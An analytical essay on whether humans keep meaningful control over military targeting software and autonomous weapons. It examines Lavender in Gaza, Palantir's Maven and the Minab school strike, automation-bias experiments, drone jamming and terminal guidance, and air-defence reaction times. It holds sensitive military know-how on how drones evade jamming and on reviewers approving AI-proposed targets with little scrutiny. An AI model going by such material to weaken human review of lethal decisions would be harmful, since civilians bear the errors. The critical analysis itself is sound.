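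Work of this kind can improve control, because a pilot who sees how reliable the picture is and where data are missing can judge better than one who sees only a target symbol. But the demonstrator only shows the requirements, and a weapon that meets them is still a long way off. There were also clear institutional interests. Airbus was the main German contractor for the aircraft, and Koch advised on the panel while his institute worked for Airbus. That does not make the reasoning wrong, and independent critics also sat on the panel, but the panel could only propose limits. FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* record the view that responsible systems are possible if people are well prepared and willing to endure "unavoidable errors", though civilians on the ground, who may have to endure those errors, have no say in accepting them.

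Another weakness is that guard rails proposed for one aircraft do not bind the partners who build the next. Janes (2020) reported that the panel would exist for as long as FCAS did. In June 2026, France and Germany gave up their joint fighter, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026). *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Airbus is continuing with seven other German companies and a group of Spanish firms. By October, Airbus was also interested in the British-Japanese-Italian fighter, according to Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026). A government doctrine would at least bind the German buyer, and Sauer had named FCAS as one of the projects that suffered from the lack of one.

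### Soldiers make mistakes too

Werner accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, thinks rationally and controls his anger. Real soldiers, he argues, are tired, frightened and biased. He cites the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha as proof that human compassion does not reliably protect civilians. Klaus adds that human failure caused many of the attacks with unusually high civilian losses that have become public in recent years.

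To support the comparison, Werner cites an estimate that mistaken identity caused 50 to 70 per cent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. He sets this against a report that 90 per cent of the recommendations from Lavender, an Israeli targeting program, were correct. He makes his conclusion depend on future evidence, but the first figure is a share of casualties and the second is a share of recommendations, so they are not directly comparable. Suppose soldiers attack 1,000 targets and misidentify ten of them, and 14 of the 20 civilians killed die in those ten attacks. Mistaken identity then accounts for 70 per cent of the civilian deaths, although the soldiers misidentified only 1 per cent of their targets. Software that is right in 90 per cent of cases would misidentify about 100 of the 1,000.

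Peace researchers can also reply that software does not eliminate human error, because people choose the training data and, as Weber points out, the criteria that make someone a suspect. A flaw in a program can recur in every copy, whereas a soldier's mistake may end with one attack. Werner is right that the mere presence of a person protects nobody. Armies should therefore test people and machines by the same measure and let each check the other, but it does not yet follow that they should remove the person. Whether machines might one day obey the law better is a separate question.

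### Losing to an army with fewer scruples

Werner's most urgent reason is Russia, which he expects to use fully autonomous weapons as soon as it can, without regard for ethical objections. He concludes that the Bundeswehr must prepare for a robotic war at machine speed, or it might become unable to defend the country as the constitution requires. Unmanned vehicles are also easier to replace, since a new tank crew needs months of training at least, while an army can take an unmanned vehicle from a depot, update its software and send it to the front. Bock and Schmarsow and Klaus also argue that the Bundeswehr will need AI because its enemies will have it. Werner expects orders for such weapons to help German industry too, which may be true but does not affect whether people control the weapons.

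Hansen and Sauer give the strongest reply. They chose the United States as their test case because it led in the technology and was especially keen on it. They conclude that even for the United States, autonomy in weapons brings no net gain in security over the medium and long term, because the technology spreads, creates new weaknesses and makes escalation more likely. If the leader cannot secure a lasting advantage, Germany has even less reason to expect one. This is a good argument against an arms race in peacetime, but it is of little use to a government whose troops are already losing ground and which has to survive the next few weeks.

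Werner's own rules weaken his case more. He would keep people involved in land combat until machines follow the law better than soldiers, although he does not expect Russia to wait. Under that rule, German troops fighting in a town would face the disadvantage he warns about. He also writes that, until fully autonomous weapons are ready, swarms under human supervision are the most effective way to multiply the Bundeswehr's strength. The threat from Russia is therefore a good reason to buy large numbers of unmanned weapons. It justifies removing human supervision from attacks only if one person can no longer supervise so many machines, or if the enemy cuts the link to them.

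## Whether approving a machine's target is still a human decision

Whether one officer can supervise hundreds of attacks depends on how much thought each approval needs. Bock and Schmarsow think the commander makes the decision by approving the attack, while Weber and Schwarz think little is left to decide by then.

Officers who approve a machine's target are making a decision about it if they would refuse it on learning a fact that ought to rule it out, as someone reaching for a glass would stop on learning that it held poison. They also need a fair chance of learning such a fact. Press reports about Gaza describe officers who hardly looked for such facts. In the American strike on a school in Iran, the officers might well have refused the target but seem not to have had the facts that ought to have ruled it out.

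### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known case is Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, written for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew website Local Call. He relied on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war.

Programmers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it then searched the army's surveillance data for people with similar features. The commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 had outlined such a program in a 2021 book published under a pen name. His examples of suspicious features included sharing a chat group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the investigation, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers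 chose the score at which someone became a suspect, so they could lengthen the list by lowering that score.

The American news programme Democracy Now! later described this list as a "kill list" of as many as 37,000 Palestinians, which sounds as if the army had already decided to kill all of them. In the original account, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The figure does not show how many of them the army attacked.

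About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to rely on the list. In the copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, one officer describes the human role as a "rubber stamp" and recalls spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure the target was a man.

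Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but that rate came from a sample of a few hundred. If the staff checked 300 names, the true rate could easily have been between 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. Some of these people had only a loose connection to an armed group, and others had none.

A 20-second check could not find most of these errors. It would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked, since the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or had taken over a militant's old phone. This officer therefore decided only whether the target was a man, because the software's score and the cut-off someone had chosen already determined whether he was classed as a militant.

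Checking the target again just before the attack might have helped. According to Abraham, the army usually bombed these men at home at night, after a program called "Where's Daddy?" reported that they had entered the house. Sometimes a long time passed between the alert and the bombing, and nobody checked whether the man was still there. In some cases he had left, and the bomb killed only his family.

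### The army's denial

The Israeli army rejects this account. In a statement to *The Guardian*, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was a list of people whom soldiers may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine every target independently and commanders to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike. Five months earlier, the army had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to another article in the AI Incident Database.

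Christopher Elliott, a researcher on war crimes, tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). They contradict each other less than they seem to, because the army describes what its rules require and Abraham's sources describe what they did. An analyst who glances at a file for 20 seconds may formally have carried out an "independent examination". The army did not say in its statement how long analysts took or how many names they rejected, although these figures would do more to refute Abraham than a description of the rules.

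His evidence is also limited, because the 20 seconds are one officer's recollection of their own habit and do not establish an average. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the systems.

The problem also remains if Lavender is described as a database. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the army used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If a database wrongly links a phone to a militant, an analyst who consults only that database will repeat the mistake, whether or not AI is involved.

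The army could have checked the names more carefully. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, which 100 analysts working eight hours a day could complete in about 23 days. Trained analysts are scarce in a war, and some of the information would have been out of date by the end. But the calculation weakens the excuse that there were too many names to check properly.

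### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, this software combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a direction of attack and a munition. Maven used language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

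*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Micah Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder, an AI news site, writes that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day. The reports do not show whether these were the same targets. If they were, people accepted nearly every suggestion. Nobody has published how many suggestions officers rejected.

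That morning, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian officials first reported 168 dead, then corrected the total to 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The older figure still circulates, sometimes altered. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media as reporting that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

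A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department reject the mission's report. If the mission is right, somebody had approved the building as a target, and the missiles did not stray from the military compound next door.

### Old data, ignored warnings and trust in software

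In March, people briefed on the American military's own inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, had taken the coordinates from outdated data. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as military because it had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. The building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

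The officials thought that new technology was probably not to blame. Former officers and others said much the same in Reed Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). They said the compound was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. Software might even have prevented the strike by comparing old and new satellite images or by searching the internet, where the school was easy to find.

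Long before such software existed, people could evidently approve a target recommended by others without making much of a decision themselves. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because the CIA had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

A different explanation puts more blame on commanders. According to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after 'bypassed warnings'*, sources told CNN that senior commanders had ignored warnings about outdated target information out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists for the start of the war. If this is true, at least some commanders made a decision in the full sense, since they knew of a reason to wait and chose not to. Better software or a longer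 check by junior staff would not have prevented that.

Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the internal review, attributed a larger role to Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and Maven then recommended it among the targets for the first day. Some staff at Central Command trusted these recommendations too much. Drawing up target lists, which had taken hours in earlier conflicts, now took minutes. According to Erfan's summary, some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent data, but it did not. Erfan blames AI in his headline, but in the text he lists it as one of three causes, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who protect civilians.

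Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. It later added functions to Maven that look for reasons to disqualify a target. This does not prove that the old version caused the strike, since a company may fix a weakness after a disaster even if that weakness did not cause it.

The explanations are compatible. An old label can enter the system, the software can pass it on, staff can take the lack of an alarm as confirmation, and a hurried commander can dismiss a general warning about the data. The label alone might have been enough to cause the strike, because Central Command could have struck the same building from a paper list. Maven's most likely contribution was to speed up the work and make an unchecked record look checked. But all these accounts rely on anonymous sources, and officials, commanders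 and the manufacturer each have an interest in blaming somebody else.

Nobody outside the inquiry knows whether Maven selected the school through its own analysis or only repeated the label, who approved the strike, how long that person looked at the file, or whether the file contained a recent picture. In October 2026, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by then. Even if Petraeus is right, his answer establishes only that someone approved the target. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, still had to judge the legality of the strike from the evidence available to outsiders.

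### How much time 1,000 targets leave

One person who reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. Ten people on duty at all times, dividing the targets among them, would have about 14 minutes per target, and 50 people would have 72 minutes. Keeping 50 people on duty in eight-hour shifts would require a staff of 150.

The 86 seconds are therefore a reason for concern, but they do not establish what happened in Iran. Central Command had many officers, and much of the work on fixed targets happens before a war. Albergotti's sources describe another human review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The number of reviewers and the hours they spent on Minab are not public.

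ProPublica reports that the Pentagon cut Central Command's ten-person team for preventing harm to civilians to a single person and later added "a handful" of staff for the Iran campaign. If the team had reviewed all 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, ten people dividing the work could have spent just under five minutes on each target, and one person 29 seconds. Even five minutes is short, but it is enough time to open a recent satellite image and notice a playground. Bloomberg reports that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school before the strike.

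### Experiments on automation bias

More time helps only if people use it to question the software. Automation bias can lead them to follow a wrong recommendation, as Lavender's reviewers reportedly did. It can also lead them to overlook a problem because the software gave no warning, which may explain why staff waited for Maven to flag old data.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both effects in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer that monitored the same instruments and gave advice. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without one. Many of those with a computer also followed its wrong advice, although other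 instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

In a second experiment, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues had some people work in crews of two and trained some participants to recognise automation bias. The crews did no better than individuals. Training made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed problems that the computer had not reported. If these results carry over to a headquarters, training might have helped Lavender's reviewers more than the staff who relied on the absence of an alert from Maven, and having a second person approve a target adds less safety than one might expect.

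Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) came closer to a military decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. More than 500 people took part in two simulations of drone strikes. They briefly saw a series of pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember how it had been marked and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their answer, and their final answers were much less accurate than their first ones.

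This result is alarming, but the experiment's design made participants more likely to defer to the robot. They were civilians relying on a fleeting memory, and people who are unsure have some reason to listen to an adviser who seems competent. An officer with a file and a current photograph has more evidence to check a recommendation against. The findings apply most to reviewers who have nothing else to go on, as was the case for an officer who had only a name and 20 seconds to decide.

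Unlike some other experiments, those in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) found that people followed advice no more often when it was presented as an algorithm's prediction than when the same advice was presented as a human expert's. The three experiments took place in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the third group consisted of civil servants. This is good evidence that people do not favour advice just because it comes from a computer. It is less reassuring about approvals, because someone who defers equally to software and to a colleague still does not check the advice, as the planners in 1999 showed.

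People's knowledge of AI seems to affect how much they rely on it. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with the help of human or AI advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew most. The study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a training course, but it gives armies a reason to be wary of short introductions to AI, which could lead officers to trust the software too much.

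A simple example shows how this bias can weaken human review. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer working independently would spot 80 of these errors and miss 20. If the reviewer defers to the software in 60 per cent of those 80 cases, only 32 wrong targets are rejected and 68 are approved. The reviewer is just as capable and still in the loop, but approves more than three times as many wrong targets.

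Armies still have reason to keep the reviewer, since without one all 100 errors would lead to attacks. People can also be more accurate than the software. According to 2024 figures cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Image recognition has improved quickly since, so the gap may be different today. If software becomes more accurate than the analysts, reviewers will rightly reject fewer proposals, but they will also find it harder to stay alert for the rare mistake.

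### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check evidence beyond the machine's recommendation. Confirming a warship on the open sea may take moments, while finding out who lives in a block of flats can take days. Commanders should therefore set the pace of attacks according to what the reviewer has to establish, but in the reports on Gaza and Iran, they started from the pace they wanted.

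The information also has to come from an independent source. At Minab, the recommendation and the military label apparently came from the same record, so an officer who checked that record would have seen the same error. A new satellite photograph could have contradicted the record. Independence matters just as much when several people check a target, because ten officers who read the same database entry are still relying on one source.

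Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could improve reviews, because software can compare images of every target on a list, which no staff has time to do. But it could also repeat the old problem if officers treat the lack of an alarm as proof that a target is sound. A safer design would show the date of the latest image for every target and require the reviewer to enter what the building is used for, so that a person has to look even when the software has found nothing.

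Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. A reviewer's doubt should be enough to hold a target back until someone resolves it, and raising one should not put the reviewer's career at risk. If CNN's sources are right, people warned about the data for Iran but could not stop the list. When reviewers can only warn, the check depends entirely on what the commander does with the warning.

Someone above the individual headquarters has to notice when these conditions are no longer met. In the United States, an office founded in 2022 is supposed to oversee the responsible use of AI across the military. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that, according to an audit, the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month of the strike. Nobody has linked these vacancies to Minab, but three people can hardly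 examine how thousands of officers handle recommendations.

### How to tell a check from a signature

An army that keeps good records can show whether its reviewers make the decisions themselves. The software can log how long each file was open, which other sources the reviewer consulted, and whether the reviewer formed a view before seeing the recommendation. Long times alone prove little, since a file can stay open while nobody is reading it. Very short times are stronger evidence that the reviewer did not really decide, because nobody can examine the information about a person's life in 20 seconds.

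The share of targets that reviewers reject is more useful alongside the software's error rate. If 10 per cent of the proposals are wrong and reviewers reject 2 per cent, they approve at least eight in ten of the wrong ones. A low share is harmless only if the software makes very few mistakes, which an army can check by having a separate team thoroughly examine a random sample. The Israeli army reportedly took such a sample before it relied on Lavender. It used the result, a 10 per cent error rate, to justify less checking, although this was a good reason for more.

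The most direct test is for instructors to plant errors in the target list during exercises, such as a clinic with an outdated military label, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch all of 50 planted errors, they probably miss fewer than 6 per cent of such errors overall. If they catch only 15, their approval is mostly a formality. The exercise has to run at wartime speed, because reviewers who do well with an hour per target may do badly with a minute.

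Such tests should also record what happened after a reviewer objected. A team that finds every planted clinic offers no protection if its commander approves the strikes anyway. An army could publish how many errors its reviewers caught and how often commanders overruled them without revealing real targets.

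## Whether jamming and speed push people out

A reviewer can question a target only while connected to the weapon and with enough time to look. In battle, jamming cuts the connection and fast weapons leave too little time. Marischka expects such pressures to push people out of the decision, whatever armies promise beforehand. Hansen and Sauer, who are not anti-militarists, partly agree. However, jamming and speed remove people from different parts of the decision.

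### What a jammer does to a drone

A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, using the picture from its camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a drone that is 5 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter receives the noise 100 times more strongly than the commands. Soldiers put jammers on the vehicles and positions they want to protect, so the link tends to fail during the final approach.

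Engineers can get around this by putting image recognition on the drone. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the link still works, and the software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it. The political scientist Olena Kryzhanivska (2025) explains in *Drohnenkrieg in der Ukraine* ("drone war in Ukraine") that the pilot gives the order to attack from outside the jammer's range. The software only has to steer the drone for the last few metres, even if the target moves.

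This is called terminal guidance. In a free search, the drone receives an area and a description of its targets and selects one itself, as the Harpy does with radars. Both kinds of drone can hit a target without a radio link, and both can use the same recognition software. But with terminal guidance, a person has already selected the target and loses only the ability to call off the attack.

How serious that loss is depends on where the link fails. In an invented example, a drone flies 20 metres a second, and its pilot can tell from 1,000 metres away what kind of vehicle is on the screen.

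| Distance from the target at which the link fails | Time to choose the target | Time without any way to abort |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 35 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 800 metres | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 1,500 metres | None | 75 seconds |

As jamming gets stronger, the time in which nobody can abort the attack grows and the pilot's time to choose a target shrinks, until there is none left. In the last row, where this happens, the army can let the drone search by itself, find another way of steering it, or do without the attack. Better cameras give the pilot more time to choose. A pilot who can recognise the vehicle from 2,000 metres has 25 seconds to choose it even in the last row.

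Hansen and Sauer name further reasons for operating drones without a link to a person. Transmissions can give away a drone's position, and remote commands always arrive with a delay. But a drone that navigates on its own is easier to deceive. In 2011 Iran apparently captured an American drone by feeding it false satellite-navigation data. A pilot watching the camera picture might have noticed that the landscape didn't match the drone's supposed position. An enemy who can no longer jam the link will try to deceive the drone instead, so armies have a purely military reason to keep a person connected where they can.

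### The evidence from Ukraine

Many of the drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies with video goggles. According to Kryzhanivska, most types hit their target 30 to 50 per cent of the time, but only about 10 per cent with inexperienced pilots. A 2024 forecast put the hit rate at about 80 per cent for FPV drones steered by AI. Russia and Ukraine have both worked intensively on machine vision since mid-2023. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology cluster, reports that FPV drones with machine vision are already in service and that the state buys them. Terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone's final approach, reportedly made attacks two to four times as effective, although the software still had trouble with poor images and with finding a tank's weak points.

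None of these gains requires the pilot to give up the choice of target. If software that finishes the attack on a target the pilot has picked raises the hit rate from 40 to 80 per cent, an army needs 125 drones for 100 hits instead of 250. Free search has other advantages: one person can launch many drones, and they can attack where no pilot can get a picture. Jamming therefore explains terminal guidance well, but the shortage of skilled personnel, which Kryzhanivska reports on both sides, is probably the stronger reason for free search.

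By summer 2025 neither country was mass-producing advanced AI drones, and in November Kryzhanivska wrote that nobody had yet observed full autonomy on the Ukrainian battlefield. Government, army and industry stressed that a person remains involved in the decision to use a weapon. This is good evidence that jamming had not yet pushed people out of that decision. But Kryzhanivska defines autonomy narrowly, as the ability to operate in complex and unpredictable surroundings with little or no human control. A drone that only looks for tanks in an empty field might not meet that definition, but it would still be an autonomous weapon under the text agreed in Geneva.

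Some of her own examples are borderline. Russian drones such as the Lancet and the V2U can navigate by themselves and head for a target despite jamming, but that does not show who selected the target. In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, the Ukrainian secret service SBU destroyed or damaged at least 20 Russian strategic aircraft. Pilots steered the drones, but AI helped to find weak points on the bombers, and attack algorithms selected targets automatically. This was terminal guidance if the algorithms selected only spots on an aircraft that a pilot had picked, but closer to a free search if they selected the aircraft, although people had chosen the airfields.

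By the same summer, Ukrainian forces had reportedly carried out more than 100 operations with swarm software from the company Swarmer, usually with three to eight drones. In a common formation, one reconnaissance drone and two attack drones coordinate an attack on a Russian trench among themselves. The officer who assigns them the trench selects the target but no longer decides which drone strikes when.

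The evidence for 2026 is thinner. In its coverage of the Minab strike, Air Force Times mentions Ukrainian operators who build semi-autonomous targeting systems and use them at the front. The term "semi-autonomous" fits terminal guidance better than free search, which is consistent with the Friedensgutachten's finding that people usually still decide. Flight logs could show how often people do not decide, but neither army has much reason to release them.

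### What happened in Libya

The best-known alleged case of free search dates from 2020, in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts described how forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of General Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, among their weapons. It classed the drone as a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability. Many newspapers presented this as the first time a robot had hunted down people on its own.

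The panel described what the drone could do, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in Libya, or killed anybody in that mode. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack unless an operator chose the target. STM had an obvious interest in saying so, but the missing data connection would fit terminal guidance onto a target already chosen by an operator as well as a free search by the drone. The wreckage cannot show which occurred, because a drone does the same damage whoever picked the target. Libya is therefore weak evidence that people have lost control, though it is better evidence that outsiders may be unable to tell whether they have.

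### A cable instead of a radio link

Jamming has no effect on a drone that trails a glass fibre behind it. The pilot's commands and the camera picture travel through the fibre, so the pilot can see the target and break off the attack until impact. The Soviet Union used the same principle in the 1970s for the Fagot, an anti-tank missile that soldiers steered through a wire.

Russia expanded production first, partly with Chinese manufacturers, and by autumn 2024 its cable drones were a serious problem for Ukrainian troops around Kursk. Kryzhanivska cites estimates that by the end of that year Russia was making about 50,000 a month and Ukraine 20,000, roughly a tenth of all production. Early models had a range of about 10 kilometres, and newer ones reach up to 40, but the longer range takes more fibre. A Russian plant in Saransk makes about 12,000 kilometres of fibre a day, enough for 1,200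 drones with 10 kilometres each but only 300 with 40.

These figures count against the idea that jamming leaves armies no choice. Under some of the heaviest jamming in any war, both sides adopted cable drones on a large scale, which keep the pilot in control to the end. They chose them because they worked, and ethics played no visible part, so the choice could change as soon as something else works better. Specialists already call cable drones a technological dead end that ties up resources needed for more modern systems. Defenders cut the fibre, often with their own drones, or hang up nets. Cable drones also don't ease the shortage of pilots, because each drone still needs one.

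A clear picture protects civilians only if the pilot wants to spare them. The journal issue containing Kryzhanivska's article also documents Russian drone attacks on Ukrainian civilians along the Dnipro.

### How many seconds an air defence has

Speed is a harder limit than jamming, because a cable can get around jamming but can't give a crew more time. The time available is the distance the incoming weapon still has to cover before it is too late to fire, divided by its closing speed. If a radar detects a low-flying weapon 20 kilometres away and the crew must fire before it comes within 5 kilometres, that distance is 15 kilometres. If the defended site does not move, the closing speed is the speed of the weapon.

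| Incoming weapon | Speed in metres per second | Time to decide | Approvals at 10 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller drone | 50 | 300 seconds | 30 |
| Cruise missile | 250 | 60 seconds | 6 |
| Supersonic missile | 700 | 21 seconds | 2 |
| Missile at five times the speed of sound | 1,700 | 9 seconds | None |

One operator can approve every shot against at most 30 drones. A second operator doubles that number, so an army can deal with large numbers of slow weapons by training more people. Extra operators don't help against the fastest missile, because none of them has the 10 seconds needed to approve a shot. Earlier detection does help, since an aircraft that spots the missile from 100 kilometres away gives the crew 56 seconds, enough for five approvals.

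Where approval is impossible, the crew can still supervise the system and stop a series of wrong shots, but they cannot prevent the first one. If the system fires every three seconds and a supervisor needs ten seconds to notice a mistake and press the stop button, at least three more shots will follow the first. Settings chosen beforehand can prevent a wrong first shot. For example, a commander who lets the system fire only at objects faster than 600 metres a second excludes every airliner, but also every ordinary cruise missile.

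Hansen and Sauer argue that this logic spreads. Once machines react faster than people, acting before the enemy can respond is such an advantage that the person on the loop falls behind and ends up out of the loop. They quote the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares such a supervisor to a distracted passenger allowed to grab the wheel of a self-driving car in fast, dense traffic. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, also concluded that armed forces would eventually hand the decision to fire over to machines completely.

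The argument from speed is convincing for a duel between weapons already in range of each other, but in most attacks the attacker can usually choose the moment. A bridge will still be there in an hour, and a rocket launcher that needs ten minutes to pack up gives the staff ten minutes to decide, not nine seconds. Commanders whose headquarters attacks 1,000 targets in a day have chosen that pace, whereas the crew of an air-defence battery has to react at the speed of the incoming missile.

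### When machines react to machines

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) describe how a war could start by accident. In their scenario, two states in a severe political crisis have sent swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each side has programmed its swarm to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because hesitating could mean losing it. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden move by a drone or a software malfunction could then make one swarm respond to an attack that never happened. The other swarm would return fire, and the crisis would become a war before any officer understood what had happened.

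They add that testing could not rule this out, because enemies do not test their software against each other. Their evidence comes from commerce, where in 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to 23.7 million dollars before one of the sellers stepped in. They also cite the New York "flash crash" of May 2010, a collapse of share prices to which automated trading contributed. Armies would lack the emergency stop that exchanges have.

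The scenario assumes that both sides have autonomous weapons, and Altmann and Sauer say expressly that the mechanism would not work against an opponent without them. It also assumes that the swarms are close together and, above all, that the software is allowed to shoot back without human approval, even though it could evade or report instead.

The last assumption matters most. If every shot provokes half a shot in reply on average, one false alarm leads to about two shots in total and the exchange dies out. If every shot provokes two, the tenth round alone has 1,024 shots, and at two seconds a round the exchange gets there in 20 seconds. In peacetime, programmers write the rule that determines how many shots a system fires in reply, and a government can make its own side's rule cautious without a treaty.

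Altmann explains that a person who holds the swarm back when in doubt will sacrifice it if the attack is real. A supersonic missile covers 5 kilometres in about seven seconds, and he considers it extremely difficult to make a responsible decision in that time. But he and Sauer describe swarm drones as potentially cheap and disposable. A government can bear the loss of a few hundred such drones more easily than the loss of a warship and its crew, so the pressure to "use them or lose them" should be weaker for these drones. The pressure grows again if the swarm protects something valuable or if losing it would decide the battle.

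Another possible objection is that the technology is not ready. *Algorithmen und Künstliche Intelligenz als Game Changer?* ("algorithms and artificial intelligence as a game changer?"), by Alwardt and Kühne (2023) at the IFSH, compares military expectations of software with what it can do. They define a game changer as a coherent technological surge that revolutionises elements of warfare. They concluded that software already multiplies the strength of armed forces but would probably not change the game in the short term. They also found that expectations often differ from real capabilities and become vaguer the further ahead people look.

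The next two years largely confirmed their view of drones, since simple FPV models had more effect in Ukraine than advanced AI. Work at headquarters changed faster, if Maven really cut the time needed to draw up target lists from hours to minutes. But the finding does little to refute Altmann and Sauer, whose scenario requires fast software with permission to fire, which old air-defence systems already have. A crude program that mistakes a reflection for a rocket may even be more dangerous than a sophisticated one.

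### Nuclear alarms and the minutes that people had

Bläsius's warning of an accidental nuclear war draws on past false alarms in which people had time to doubt the machine. Altmann counts about a dozen known cases from the Cold War in which warning systems wrongly reported nuclear missiles and crews prepared to launch their own. The causes included sunlight reflected off clouds and a training tape that someone had accidentally loaded into the warning system. On 26 September 1983, a "counterattack" might have followed if the Soviet lieutenant colonel Stanislav Petrov had not judged an alarm to be false.

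An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine in a forward position takes about ten. That is very little time to decide about a nuclear war, but ten minutes is more than 80 times as long as the seven seconds between two swarms. In that time, people could check a second sensor or call a colleague. The record is only partly reassuring, because twelve correct decisions out of twelve would be compatible with people failing about one time in five.

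The political situation also affects how people read an alarm. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on a calm day is one in a million, an alarm has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being genuine, and an officer is right to wait. If the chance in a crisis is one in 100, the same alarm has about a 91 per cent chance of being genuine, so the officer has much less reason to doubt it, even though the screen and the ten minutes available are the same.

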